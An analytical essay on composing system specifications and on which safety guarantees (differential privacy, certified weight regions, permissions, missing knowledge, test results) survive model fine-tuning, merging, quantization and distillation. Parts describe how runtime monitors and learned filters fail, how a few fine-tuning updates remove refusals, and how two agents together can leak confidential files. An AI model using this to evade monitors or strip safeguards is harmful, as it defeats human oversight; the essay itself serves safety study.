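Let $M_1$ be "$c$ is always 0" and $M_2$ be "$d$ is always 0". Process 1 ensures $M_1$ given $M_2$, because it then only copies 0s, and process 2 ensures $M_2$ given $M_1$ for the same reason. The circular conclusion is correct here, and we can prove it by induction on the length of the run. Both variables are 0 in the first state. Suppose both have been 0 for the first $n$ states. Then $M_2$ has held for $n$ states, so process 1's contract guarantees that $c$ is 0 in the next state. Likewise, process 2's contract guarantees that $d$ is 0. Both variables are therefore 0 after any finite number of steps. Any violation would occur after a finite number of steps, so an infinite run has none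 either.

The proof uses the two contracts and never looks at the code. It works for any pair of processes that satisfy them.

Now let $M_1$ be "$c$ eventually equals 1" and $M_2$ be "$d$ eventually equals 1". Process 1 still meets its contract, because if $d$ becomes 1 and stays there long enough to copy, $c$ becomes 1 too. Process 2 meets its contract for the same reason. But together the processes copy zeros forever, so neither variable becomes 1. The induction fails because there is no first moment at which $M_1$ or $M_2$ is violated. Abadi and Lamport call these violations "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant".

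### Conditions for the rule

The Composition Theorem in *Conjoining Specifications* gives general conditions for combining contracts. Let $\overline{M}$ be the part of $M$ that a finite run can refute, which means $M$ without its liveness demands. For two parts with contracts $E_1 \triangleright M_1$ and $E_2 \triangleright M_2$, the whole satisfies $E \triangleright M$ if

$$\overline{E} \wedge \overline{M_1} \wedge \overline{M_2} \ \Rightarrow\ E_1 \wedge E_2$$

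$$E \wedge M_1 \wedge M_2 \ \Rightarrow\ M$$

and if the whole also keeps the refutable part of its promise for one step after its own environment fails. The first line requires that each part's assumption follow from what the other part and the outside world promise, with all liveness demands removed. The second requires that the parts' promises add up to the promise one wants for the whole.

The "eventually" example fails at the first line. After any finite run, $c$ can still become 1, so $\overline{M_1}$ excludes nothing, and neither does $\overline{M_2}$. Together they can't imply that either variable ever becomes 1. In practice the theorem applies only when the assumptions are safety properties in the verification sense, though the guarantees may include liveness.

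Abadi and Lamport prove that, under a reasonable condition on the environment, moving a liveness assumption into the guarantee does not change which implementations are correct. In the copying example, process 1 would then guarantee, with no assumption, that "if $d$ eventually equals 1, so does $c$", and process 2 would guarantee the converse. These guarantees can validly be combined, but together they show only that either both variables eventually become 1 or neither does, which is also true of two processes that copy zeros forever.

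The parts also have to be separate. Abadi and Plotkin use a slightly weaker contract, in which the guarantee lasts at least as long as the assumption, without the extra step. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are both "$x$ is always 0", every process satisfies that contract, including one that sets $x$ to 1. Their rule therefore requires different processes to be responsible for $M_1$ and $M_2$, so that no single step can violate both. Neither property can then fail first, because each lasts at least as long as the other.

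### Replacing one part

Contracts are especially useful when someone changes a part. *Conjoining Specifications* describes a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The first process holds $a$ and the second holds $b$. Whenever the numbers differ, the process with the larger number subtracts the smaller from it. Starting from $a = 12$ and $b = 18$, the second process reduces 18 to 6, the first reduces 12 to 6, and both stop at the correct answer.

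Suppose a programmer replaces the first process with a version that copies $b$ into a private variable and later subtracts the copy. The new version can go wrong if $b$ changes between the copy and the subtraction. For example, if $a$ is 12 and $b$ drops from 5 to 3 just after the copy, the new version leaves $a$ at 7, whereas the original would have subtracted the current value and left 9. But the new version meets the original specification as long as $b$ never changes while $a > b$. The other process's specification guarantees this, because it allows changes to $b$ only when $b > a$.

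The programmer therefore doesn't need to analyse the new code together with the other process's code. Someone else could replace the other process in the same way, and each would need to check only their own new process against its old specification. This modular guarantee covers any replacement that meets the old specification under the stated assumption, but a version that subtracted $b$ twice would need a new proof.

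Lamport later became sceptical about how much work this approach saves. In *Composition*, he argues that splitting a proof between components usually makes it longer, because someone has to invent and check assumptions as well as carry out the steps of a direct proof. He makes an exception for parts small enough for a computer to check exhaustively, and he accepts that the method is unavoidable for a component that people will use in several systems.

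Size is a serious obstacle to either approach. Lamport estimates that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the detailed specification. He compares a caching algorithm whose specification takes 50 lines with a protocol for a new computer that takes 1,900, and expects the second proof to be about 1,500 times as long.

### A secret that leaks when two parts meet

Some properties of a system depend on all its possible runs together. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a limit on the average response time over all possible runs, which no single run can satisfy or violate. A limit on the average within each long run, however, is a property of single runs.

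Secrecy is a more important example. Computer security researchers divide users into high-level users, whose activity is secret, and low-level users, who shouldn't learn about it. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference requires that nothing high-level users do affects what low-level users see. In a system whose outputs depend only on its inputs, one can test this by deleting the high-level users' inputs and checking that the low-level users' outputs stay the same.

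Many systems can respond to the same input in more than one way, and McCullough extended the definition to cover them. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, explain the idea from the observer's side. Someone who sees only the public events can list every run that would have looked the same, and a security property requires that certain runs be on that list. In a simplified version of McCullough's definition, for any two runs $s$ and $t$ in the system's set $R$,

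$$\exists u \in R:\quad \text{secret inputs}(u) = \text{secret inputs}(s), \quad \text{public events}(u) = \text{public events}(t)$$

Whatever the observer sees, any secret input that the system could have received is still possible.

McCullough found that two systems can each meet this requirement while the system formed by connecting them does not. McLean (1994) works through the example in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*. Each system receives secret requests and eventually answers every one. When it processes a public "cancel" command, it may report "nothing to cancel" if it has answered every request so far, but it may also stay silent. Alone, neither system reveals anything about its secret requests. Silence is always allowed, and a report is possible after any number of requests because the system may have answered them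 all.

The two systems can also be connected in a loop, so that each system's answers become the other's requests and the first passes the cancel command to the second. Once a single secret request enters the loop, it circulates forever, so one of the systems always has something left to answer and they can't both report "nothing to cancel". An observer who sees both systems report this therefore knows that no secret request has arrived.

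McLean also shows that this leak can appear where there was none before. Suppose that a system with nothing to cancel reports it half the time, and that each system alone works too fast for anyone to catch it with an unanswered request. Each system's report then has a 50% chance of appearing, whatever the secret users do. In the loop, the chances depend on the secret input:

| Public reports of "nothing to cancel" | No secret request | Secret request |
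|---|---|---|
| Neither system | 25% | 50% |
| First system only | 25% | 25% |
| Second system only | 25% | 25% |
| Both systems | 25% | 0% |

A malicious program on the secret side could use this difference to send messages, so the combined system leaks steadily even though neither part leaks on its own. McLean puts the channel's capacity at about 0.17 bits per symbol, though these probabilities give 0.16.

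### Why sets of runs behave differently

Noninterference can also fail when a developer does nothing more than make a design more specific, a step called refinement. Suppose a system has one secret bit and one public bit, and its design allows every combination:

$$R = \{(0,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,0),\ (1,1)\}$$

The public bit reveals nothing about the secret one. A programmer then writes code that always makes the two bits equal, which leaves

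$$R' = \{(0,0),\ (1,1)\}$$

The design permits both runs, so the code correctly implements it by the usual standard. But anyone who sees the public bit now knows the secret.

A refinement that only removes runs can't break a property of single runs. If a system's runs $R$ all belong to the set $P$ of acceptable runs, then so do the remaining runs $R'$, because $R' \subseteq R \subseteq P$. Noninterference requires certain runs to exist, so removing runs can break it. McLean uses this to prove that no set $P$ of acceptable runs can express noninterference. A system that can produce every possible run satisfies noninterference, so $P$ would have to contain every run, and then every system would satisfy it. The Composition Principle of Abadi and Lamport therefore doesn't apply to noninterference.

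These security properties generally survive when two systems run side by side (a product) or when one passes its output to the other (a cascade). They generally don't survive feedback, where the second system's output also returns to the first, and McLean identifies feedback as the cause of McCullough's failure. In a cascade, the second system has to accept what the first produces. Feedback also requires the first to accept what the second returns at every step, which eliminates many more runs, possibly including the run $u$ that keeps the secret.

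The loop in McCullough's example shows how subtle this is. For any finite time, McLean can find a run of each system that contains both a secret request and a "nothing to cancel" report, such that the two runs fit together until then. No single pair fits together forever. (A similar gap separates a safeguard that withstands some chosen number of training steps from one that withstands every number.)

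McLean proves that two secrecy properties, separability and noninference, do survive feedback. Separability requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public one, as if secret and public users were on separate machines. This rules out some harmless systems, such as a secret log of public activity, because the log's contents depend on public events, even though public users learn nothing from it. Noninference is weaker, requiring only that deleting all the secret events from a run leave another run that the system can produce, but it can also rule out the secret log.

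Zakinthinos and Lee found a less restrictive alternative, the "perfect security property", which permits the secret log. They prove that connecting two systems with this property produces a system that also has it, provided that each of the two can accept any input at any time. They also prove that no weaker property of the same general type prevents all flow of information to public users. Some properties that concern sets of runs therefore do compose, but a designer has to choose the property with composition in mind.

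All these definitions concern which runs are possible, not how likely they are. If the public bit in the example above matched the secret one 99% of the time, all four combinations would still be possible. The system would therefore satisfy even separability, although an observer could guess the secret correctly almost every time.

### Two safe agents and a forbidden goal

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a theorem on this question for AI agents, programs in which a model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. Spera represents an agent as a set $A$ of capabilities and rules under which some capabilities jointly produce another. The closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ contains everything the agent can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

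The proof needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden, and one rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

For example, one agent might be able to read confidential files and another to send e-mail outside the company. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can, because leaking requires both abilities. If every ability had only a single prerequisite, one of the agents could already do alone anything they could do together.

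This is the simplest form of feature interaction, and Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Researchers in logic programming and computer security already knew that combining permissions can have such effects. Spera offers a precise version for AI agents, with methods for checking them.

Spera also draws a stronger conclusion, that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". This doesn't follow. Suppose a designer picks a set $K$ of capabilities that is safe as a whole and admits only components whose capabilities all belong to $K$. For any number of such components,

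$$A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_n \subseteq K \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{cl}(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_n) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}(K)$$

and $\mathrm{cl}(K)$ contains nothing forbidden. The designer can check each component separately, and every combination is safe. In the example, $K$ could be $\{u_1\}$, so that agents may read confidential files but none may send e-mail outside. The argument uses only Spera's own result that every subset of a safe set is safe. The theorem shows that it isn't enough to check whether each component can reach the forbidden goal alone, but other checks on components can be enough.

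Banning a useful capability is a high price, and a contract about sharing can be less restrictive. Spera's model assumes that agents who work together pool everything they have. Suppose instead that agent 1 shares only the capabilities in $S_1$ and agent 2 only those in $S_2$. They can then reach

$$\mathrm{cl}(A_1 \cup S_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{cl}(A_2 \cup S_1)$$

If the file reader never passes on confidential content and the e-mail agent never sends messages on the reader's behalf, neither reaches $f$, although the company has both capabilities. The contract must cover every route between the agents, including shared folders and people who work with both. It may also be hard to enforce, because "this summary reveals nothing confidential" is a secrecy requirement like the ones above.

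Spera distinguishes the theorem from assume-guarantee reasoning because neither agent in the example breaks its guarantee. That is true if the guarantee is only that an agent can't reach $f$ alone. A fuller contract for the file reader would assume that its output never goes to anything that can send it outside. The e-mail agent's contract doesn't guarantee this, so the file reader's assumption would fail the first condition of the Composition Theorem, and the designer would find the problem before connecting the two agents.

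In Spera's model, checking one team of agents is quick, because computing a closure takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule set. Finding every minimal dangerous combination in advance is much harder. The larger practical problem is knowing the rules, because a new tool can add rules that nobody has written down, and a set $K$ that was safe before may become unsafe.

Joint dependencies seem to be common. Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Most are presumably harmless, like an itinerary that requires both a flight and a hotel booking, so the figure does not measure how often agents become dangerous together. An automatic rule labelled the ToolBench records. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 by hand agreed well with each other, but Spera doesn't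 report how often the rule missed dependencies or found false ones in ToolBench. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks but had no results from them yet.

Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and discloses a provisional patent on the paper's methods, so has a commercial interest in the view that checking components separately is not enough. At least one of the paper's other theorems is wrong. It states that adding a capability to a larger set never brings a bigger gain than adding it to a smaller one. In the three-capability example, adding $u_2$ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to $\{u_1\}$ gains two. The paper's performance guarantee for a method of choosing new capabilities relies on that theorem, so the proof of the guarantee fails too. The result about two safe agents does not depend on the theorem.

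## Which safety guarantees carry over to a modified model

Composition theorems such as Abadi and Lamport's cover parts that meet at an interface, such as two processes that together compute a greatest common divisor. Fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation change the inside of a single part. One could treat the modified model as a replacement part, but one would then have to prove that it meets the old specification. Nobody has specified refusal behavior precisely enough for such a proof, and the original developer had only test results for the original model.

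Some guarantees do survive changes to the weights. Each depends on an assumption that fixes the class $\mathcal{T}$ of changes it covers.

### Privacy that later processing cannot undo

Differential privacy limits how much a training procedure reveals about any one record in its data. Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026), in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible results,

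$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, swapping one person's record for another's can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The usual training method achieves this by capping each example's influence on an update and adding random noise.

Suppose someone later applies an operation $h$ to the trained weights without using $D$ again. The result falls in $S$ exactly when the weights fall in $h^{-1}(S)$, the set of weights that $h$ sends into $S$. The definition covers every set of weights, including that one, so

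$$\Pr[h(M(D))\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[h(M(D'))\in S] + \delta$$

Choices of $h$ include fine-tuning on unrelated data, quantization, distillation with public prompts and a deliberate attempt to extract the records. The guarantee holds for every $h$, including methods not yet invented, so it covers more than testing could establish.

A developer can easily break the condition on reusing $D$ by accident. AWQ and GPTQ fit the rounded weights to a sample of text, and taking that sample from the private data reuses $D$.

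Merging can also use up more of the privacy budget. If two models with budgets of 1 and 2 come from separate training runs on the same data, releasing both uses at most 3. Their average is computed from the two models, so it also stays within 3. It can exceed 2, however, because averaging cancels some of the noise that protects the records. Yin and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each model is the true average of the data plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The midpoint of two such models has noise of variance only $\sigma^2/2$, so it reveals more than either model does. Releasing one of the two models at random avoids this and, with $\delta = 0$, stays within a budget of 2.

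Someone who downloads two private models may know their privacy budgets but not how their developers trained them. Yin and colleagues prove that in that case, no merging method can guarantee a budget between the two unless its result hardly depends on the less private model. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) points out that if the models were trained on separate datasets, each record affects at most one of them, so merging models with budgets of 1 and 2 gives a model with a budget of 2.

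Differential privacy protects individual training records, so its guarantee weakens when the same fact appears in many of them. If a fact appears in 20 records, changing all of them turns a privacy budget of 1 into 20, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Differential privacy can therefore stop a model from revealing one patient's file, but it can't prevent the model from learning a dangerous method that many documents describe.

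### Certificates for small weight changes

A certificate can instead limit how far the weights move. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, study classifiers, which give each possible label a score and choose the highest. The margin $\gamma$ is the correct label's score minus the best of the others. Let $L$ be the network's sensitivity, meaning that a weight change of length $\|\Delta w\|$ moves the list of scores by at most $L\|\Delta w\|$. The gap between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt2$ times that amount, so the decision can change only if

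$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\Delta w\|$$

If the margin is 0.8 and the sensitivity is 4, a weight change of 0.1 can shift the margin by at most 0.57, so the decision stays the same. A change of 0.3 could shift it by up to 1.70, which is more than the margin, so the certificate doesn't guarantee the decision, though it might still stay the same.

Evans and Tanner applied the bound to an image classifier that they had deliberately trained to misbehave after pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the sensitivity about 564. When they pruned 10% of the weights, the bound on the change in margin was 1.61, so the certificate covered that amount of pruning. The certificate was very cautious, since the bound exceeded the margin at 12% pruning, where it was 10.76, but the decision didn't change until 17%, where the bound was 72.87. It also falls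 short of a full proof, because they estimated the sensitivity at the original weights, while the theorem needs a value that holds throughout the change. For Phi-2, a small language model, they estimated how much compression its answers can tolerate on a few samples.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* certifies a whole region of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give every weight an interval and calculate the worst error that any combination of weights inside the intervals could produce. They then widen the intervals as far as a chosen error limit allows. If later training takes a weight outside its interval, the method moves it back to the nearest endpoint. The guarantee holds for any training data or algorithm.

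The error limit applies to all future inputs, but a developer can measure the error rate only on a sample, so the method adds a correction. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is about 3.9 percentage points.

Anyone with the intervals and the modified weights could quickly check whether a derivative model lies inside such a region, without trusting whoever modified it. A weighted average of two models inside the region is also inside it, so the certificate would cover merging by averaging. It would also cover rounding if every weight stays within its interval. Adding two full task vectors is riskier, because two changes in the same direction can together push a weight outside its interval.

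The main obstacle is the size of language models. The calculated bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and in a deep network the intervals for early layers may become so narrow that those layers can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits, the last layer of a larger image classifier, and text classifiers that take a language model's numerical summaries of text as input. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning and reports that the bounds also loosen with depth there.

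### Reusing a proof after an update

A developer could also reuse the old proof to prove the property again in less time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) does this for verifiers that check a network's output for every input in a region. The verifier first calculates a bound on the output. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular neuron is active and one where it isn't, and tries again. The paper's tool, IVAN, saves the useful splits from the original network and starts from them when it checks the updated one.

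IVAN speeds up the check of a modified network, but it doesn't carry the old guarantee over, and the check may show that the property no longer holds. Ugare and colleagues explain that neural networks are harder to recheck than ordinary programs because a typical program edit affects a small part of the code, while an update to a network often changes weights in many layers. In their small worked example, IVAN needs three bounds where a fresh proof needs nine. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions.

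Even the time saved can be small. Another technique stores regions of a network's internal activations that a verifier has shown to be safe, and ends a later check early if the activations in that check fall inside a stored region. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) tested this technique on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons and found that the benefit varied widely. Their improved version was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing one.

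A guarantee can carry over to a modified network without a new proof if there is a bound on how much its outputs differ from the original's. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses such a bound to transfer results from a pruned network to the original. If no score differs by more than $\tau$ on any input in the region being verified, then the margin between any two scores differs by at most $2\tau$. A decision whose margin stays above $2\tau$ throughout the region in one network therefore also holds there in the other. The hard part is finding a $\tau$ that is valid for every input in the region.

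No such certificate yet covers a large language model's refusals, partly because these models are so large. A refusal is also a sequence of tokens, so the certificate would need a sufficient margin at each one. When a model samples its tokens at random, an unlikely one can appear even if the margin is large. A certificate for one prompt doesn't cover any other, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Finally, the verifier would need a formal definition of a harmful request.

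### Limits outside the weights

An agent without permission to send e-mail can't send any, whatever model it uses. This guarantee survives any change to the weights because software outside the model enforces it, though a more capable derivative might find a flaw in that software that the original model missed.

Permissions can also depend on what the agent has already done. A monitor can check each action and stop the run before a forbidden one. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites Fred Schneider's result that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties in the verification sense. The monitor's decisions can depend only on what has happened so far, so if it stops a run at some step, it must also stop every other run that began the same way. It can therefore catch only violations that appear after finitely many steps and that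 nothing later could repair.

A monitor can enforce a rule such as "send nothing outside the company after opening a confidential file", but not a liveness property such as "eventually answer the customer". It also can't enforce noninterference in general, because that depends on other runs that the monitor doesn't see. The rule about confidential files is a stricter substitute for noninterference. It blocks many harmless messages, and an outsider might still notice that the messages had stopped and infer that the agent had opened a confidential file.

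Franco and Gershenson are more pessimistic about controlling agents that write and run programs. They prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs the dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will run the dangerous program requires deciding whether the harmless one finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can find the answer, but it can take impractically long.

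They conclude from this that filters and lists of approved tools can only ever be imperfect, which is true of a filter that has to classify every program correctly. But a filter can avoid the problem by rejecting every program it can't show to be harmless, though it will also reject many useful ones. Permissions don't depend on predicting what a program will do. For example, a program can't send an e-mail from a computer with no connection to the outside world, even if nobody can analyse the program.

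A learned filter such as Llama Guard stays in place when someone changes the model behind it, but its measured accuracy may not carry over. For example, if the original model writes a harmful reply in 1% of test conversations and the filter misses 10% of those replies, a harmful reply gets through in 0.1% of conversations. If a derivative writes harmful replies in 40% of conversations, that figure rises to 4% even if the filter works as well as before. If the derivative's style also makes the filter miss 20% of harmful replies, it rises to 8%. Llama Guard's mistakes on one-letter replies show that a change of style can affect such classifiers.

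### Knowledge that the model never had

A model that never learned a dangerous method can't reveal it when its refusals weaken. Quantization, which can restore knowledge removed by unlearning, can't restore knowledge the model never had. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained on filtered data, show how durable such a gap in knowledge can be. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call data filtering one of the most durable defences now available, but cite evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples can break leading unlearning methods.

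The guarantee holds only while nothing later supplies the missing knowledge. If $D_0$ is the original training data and $D_1$ is the fine-tuning data, the developer has to consider everything a model could work out from both together, written $\mathrm{cl}(D_0\cup D_1)$ in the notation for agents' capabilities. This set can contain a dangerous method even when neither $\mathrm{cl}(D_0)$ nor $\mathrm{cl}(D_1)$ does, for example if each dataset describes half of the method. Merging adds whatever the other models learned, and distillation adds whatever the teacher passes on. A search tool can supply the missing text at run time without changing the weights.

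Differential privacy has a proof, whereas developers can establish that a model lacks certain knowledge only by testing for it. Filters miss some of the documents that contain the knowledge, and the model may infer it from the documents that remain.

### What a test result covers

If a model fails independently with probability $p$ on each trial, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, one sets this equal to 0.05:

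$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 trials without a failure, $p_{\max}$ is 0.99%. Three failures in 300 would raise it to about 2.6%. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that real use resembles the test. Testing 300 rewordings of ten requests provides much less evidence than testing 300 separate requests. An attacker who searches for a prompt that works isn't drawing from the test distribution, so the 1% figure doesn't apply to attacks.

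The result also belongs to one checkpoint. It can partly carry over to a derivative if someone measures how differently the two models respond to the same prompts. Let $a$ and $b$ be the failure rates of the original and the derivative, and let $K$ be the average KL divergence between their distributions over whole responses. Then

$$b \le a + \sqrt{K/2}$$

This bound follows from Pinsker's inequality and is usually too loose to help. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average of 0.0001 per token gives $K = 0.02$ for a 200-token response. The derivative's failure rate could then be up to 10 percentage points higher than the original's. Measuring $K$ means running at least one model on the test prompts and scoring its responses with both, which is unlikely to take much less compute than repeating the safety test.

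The table applies each guarantee to the four kinds of change:

| Guarantee | Fine-tuning | Merging | Quantization | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Holds if the new data exclude the private records | Budgets add if the models share data | Holds if the method doesn't reuse the private data | Holds if the prompts don't come from the private data |
| Certified weight region | Holds inside the region | Holds for averages of models inside the region | Holds if rounding stays inside the region | Doesn't pass from teacher to student |
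| Permissions outside the weights | Hold in the same environment | Hold in the same environment | Hold in the same environment | Hold in the same environment |
| Missing knowledge | Holds if the new data don't supply it | Holds if the other models don't supply it | Holds if the method adds no training data | Holds if neither teacher nor student has it |
| Test result | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |

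### Why refusals need a new test

Refusals are a behaviour of the model, and later processing can change behaviour with almost any data, including everyday instructions. Differential privacy and missing knowledge instead concern information that the weights lack, which later processing can't recover without another source.

A certified weight region looks more promising, because a refusal is an output and it is possible in principle to bound a model's outputs. But no valid certificate can cover a change that breaks the property. Guo and colleagues removed most of one model's refusals with 25 ordinary updates, so a certificate for those refusals would have to exclude the weights that the updates reached. It might still cover smaller changes, such as mild rounding.

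Permissions control a model's actions, so they can't replace refusals, which limit what it writes. Blocking a harmful explanation requires a monitor that classifies text by its meaning. In practice, this is a learned filter with its own error rate.

General dispositions are at least as hard to guarantee as refusals. Honesty tests compare two answers from the same model, so honesty in that sense is a relation between two runs, like noninterference, and a monitor that sees only one conversation can't enforce it. Fine-tuning can also have bad effects in areas far from its subject, as it did in the insecure-code experiments. For both refusals and dispositions, developers must rely on test results, which apply only to the model tested.

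### Contracts around a learned part

Engineers can still prove properties of a system that contains a learned part if the rest of the system doesn't rely too heavily on that part. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) built a tool for such proofs, *ScenicProver*, and tried it on a simulated car that brakes automatically. The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, a laser and a camera that uses machine learning, and takes the median of the three readings.

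The radar and laser have guaranteed error limits under certain conditions, such as no rain or snow for the laser. The camera has no guarantee. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them or equals one of the two, so if the radar and laser are both within a metre of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. Someone could therefore fine-tune or replace the camera's model without affecting this guarantee. A separate filter applies the brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, and the team used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove that it does so.

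In other conditions, the team tests the car in simulation. Each test gives a probability that a contract holds, together with a level of confidence. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold together with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

If the evidence for each contract is independent, the confidence levels multiply, so two contracts that each hold with 99% probability at 99.9% confidence both hold with 98% probability at 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues report that mixing proofs and tests gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. Their case studies are simplified, and in the car example the sensor readings are just the true distance with errors added.

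They also argue that developers need to re-examine only the components that changed. This is right for components with proofs, but less clear for those with only test results, because the probabilities come from runs of the whole system. Retraining the camera's model can change how the car drives, and therefore the situations that every other part has to handle.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a similar approach for vehicles and robots that use large models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write that applying formal verification directly to such models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend contracts at the model's interfaces, a monitor that checks the system as it runs, and a simpler verified controller that takes over when something goes wrong. This is a research agenda and not yet a demonstrated method.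 The approach also suits vehicles better than chatbots, because "keep ten metres away" is much easier to define and check than "don't give harmful advice".

### Safety cards that lapse

Most people who download a model learn about its safety from its model card, a page of documentation that comes with the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The study counts 75.2% as having safety-specific fields, but this figure is probably too high because it comes from a keyword search. One of the search terms for chemical, biological and nuclear risks matches the word "capabilities", so a card that only mentions a model's reasoning capabilities could count.

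Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card whose results apply only to one release and checkpoint. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. Distillation, merging and alignment retraining are listed as changes that require a new safety evaluation. Quantization isn't listed, but the rule on redistribution should cover uploaded quantized copies. The card would also list the model's ancestry, including any models that wrote its training data. This would help people judge whether knowledge missing from an earlier model is still missing and whether hidden traits could have passed from a teacher model.

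Treating every result as void once a model is modified is the right default for refusals, but it discards useful information about other guarantees. For example, a privacy budget remains valid after someone rounds the weights. The template does ask modifiers to mark which parts of the old card still hold, but it would be more useful for the original developer to list the assumption behind each guarantee so that modifiers could check whether it still holds. The suggested minimum after fine-tuning, a spot check of key scenarios, is also weak. Even if 30 independent prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 9.5%.

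Tse and colleagues similarly say that developers should re-test the affected components after any material change to training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Under their framework, a model also qualifies for unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and possible modified versions, including ones that no longer refuse harmful requests.

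### Legal duties and the size of a change

These proposals are voluntary. The main laws on general-purpose models assign duties largely by the amount of computation used in training. Chae and colleagues give the thresholds as $10^{25}$ operations for the European Union's strictest rules and $10^{26}$ for California's. California's main duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. EU law generally requires developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but it exempts models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. Someone who modifies an exempt model may therefore have no legal right to the safety information they need.

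The European Commission also uses computation to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Under its July 2025 guidelines, that person or company counts as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Changes that remove refusals can fall far below the threshold of a third of the original computation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Computation for full fine-tuning of the same model grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the threshold would be about five trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with five passes through 100 examples. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, that is 500,000 tokens, or a ten-millionth of the threshold.

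The threshold may still be a reasonable way to decide who counts as a provider. If every small fine-tuning run made someone a provider, the duties would fall on large numbers of hobbyists and small companies, most of whose models do little harm. But staying below the threshold is not evidence that a model has kept its safety properties. The threshold also leaves a gap in responsibility, because the original developer tested a different model and the modifier may have no duty as a provider to test the new one.
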